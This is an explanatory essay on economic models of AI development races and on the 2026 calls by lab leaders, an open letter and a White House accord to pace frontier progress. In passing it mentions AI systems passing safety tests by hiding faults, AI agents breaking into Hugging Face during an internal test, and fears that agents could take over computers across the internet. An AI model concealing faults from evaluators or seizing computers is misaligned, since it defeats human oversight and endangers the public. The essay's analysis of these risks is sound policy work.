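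Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the latter's example with two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, telling everyone how capable each team is raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 83%. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and the threat of a renewed race discourages both from trying to pull ahead.

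In a 2022 model by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities publicly usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Companies can usually respond to each other over months or years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the present situation. Armstrong's may fit better near the end of a race, if one breakthrough would settle it before anyone could react.

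The version with hidden models also assumes that a model does no harm before its release. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so a secret lead can endanger everyone as well as be unfair to competitors.

### Methods that make AI both safer and more capable

None of these models, as written, includes a method with a negative alignment tax. In Armstrong's model, teams lose speed whenever they add safety, and in Trager's, companies give up performance to reduce risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at a fixed speed regardless of what the firms do.

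In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) come closest to modeling a negative alignment tax. In their model, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The parameter $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and they interpret it as the size of the safety tax. They note that this tax could be low or even negative when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

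Suppose a company quadruples its spending on both, and each kind of work has square-root returns, so that four times the spending normally gives twice the result. The odds that this company avoids causing a disaster then change by a factor of

$$4^{(1-\theta)/2}$$

The odds halve if $\theta$ is 2, double if it is 0, and quadruple if it is −1. Cheaper computing therefore makes AI more dangerous when $\theta$ is above 1 and safer when it is below. Close competition also does less harm when $\theta$ is low, because companies of similar strength can then keep their safety high. But this is only a partial exception, because although a negative $\theta$ makes safety easier to achieve as performance improves, a company that buys more safety in Jensen and colleagues' model still gets no closer to winning.

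In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a method that makes AI both safer and more useful would change several parameters at once. RLHF made capable models much easier to sell, which amounts to a higher $\alpha$. In the first row of the table, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the hazard needed to justify pacing from 0.10 to 0.125. The actual hazard is 0.12, so pacing stops being worthwhile even though AI is just as dangerous as before. If the method also makes AI somewhat less dangerous, the case for pacing weakens further.

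Paul Christiano argues that RLHF made later safety research possible, which has the opposite effect in this model because it means a higher $g$. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 along with the change in $\alpha$, the hazard needed for pacing returns to 0.10 and pacing is worthwhile again. The effect on pacing therefore depends on whether a method does more for sales or for the speed of further safety work, and nobody has measured RLHF's effect on that speed.

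In the models, companies also know how dangerous their systems are. Real companies have to rely on tests, and a system may pass by hiding its faults. Suppose a new safety training method makes the hazard look like 0.05 but leaves it at 0.12. The method then does harm, because it leads both firms to race when they wrongly think racing is worthwhile. They expect a 39% risk over ten years but face a 70% risk.

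Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm that a disaster does to everyone else. They note that if firms cared about this harm, pacing would be easier to sustain. Their model also has only two firms, and more competitors would probably raise the risk. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53% with two firms, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

### The calls to pace the frontier

By the time Fudenberg and Koh published their model on September 24, 2026, the leading companies were openly discussing a slowdown. In July, employees of those companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to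 slow down alone.

The letter began with more than 1,100 signatures and later had nearly 1,400. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, who led the team that made ChatGPT, also signed. He said he would like companies to start designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

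On September 12, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. This would mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models and having outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported a voluntary slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh say that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk did too.

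Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the break-in raised the companies' estimate of $h$, which favours pacing. The second is his view that today's models are much better material for safety research. This amounts to a higher $g$, which also favours pacing.

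His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. That is a good reason for the public to want a slowdown, but it can make companies more eager to race. If top speed rises from 1 to $v$, the hazard needed for pacing becomes $(v - g)(\alpha - \beta)$. In the first row of the table, doubling the top speed raises the required hazard from 0.10 to 0.30. If the speed of safety work doubled too, the required hazard would still rise to 0.20. It rises because a company that holds back gives up more growth when the top speed is higher.

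Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as unable to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking away whatever the other does, so promises don't work without enforcement. The outlook is better in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm wants to pace as long as the other does. But if a rival can hide its progress for too long, the same firms do face something like a prisoner's dilemma, and eight months is long enough in the example.

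This makes the first of Amodei's three steps especially important. He wants each leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention the same arrangement as a way for rivals to learn about progress before a release, which would help sustain pacing. However, evaluators can inform rivals only if they are allowed to tell outsiders what they find.

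Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Some critics object that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, where he expects verification to be a serious challenge.

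Gan is much less optimistic about voluntary measures. If one of the three companies in the model slows to the best common speed, the other two cut the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

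The two models disagree largely because the companies in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole period. They can't watch a rival and respond, so they can't threaten to race if it speeds up. Gan acknowledges that letting them respond could change the result. Real companies can respond, but they see one another's progress late and imperfectly.

On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI and has no penalties, and predicts that it won't slow the race. It also doesn't require the companies to publish the audits, so it may do little to help one company find out that another has sped up.
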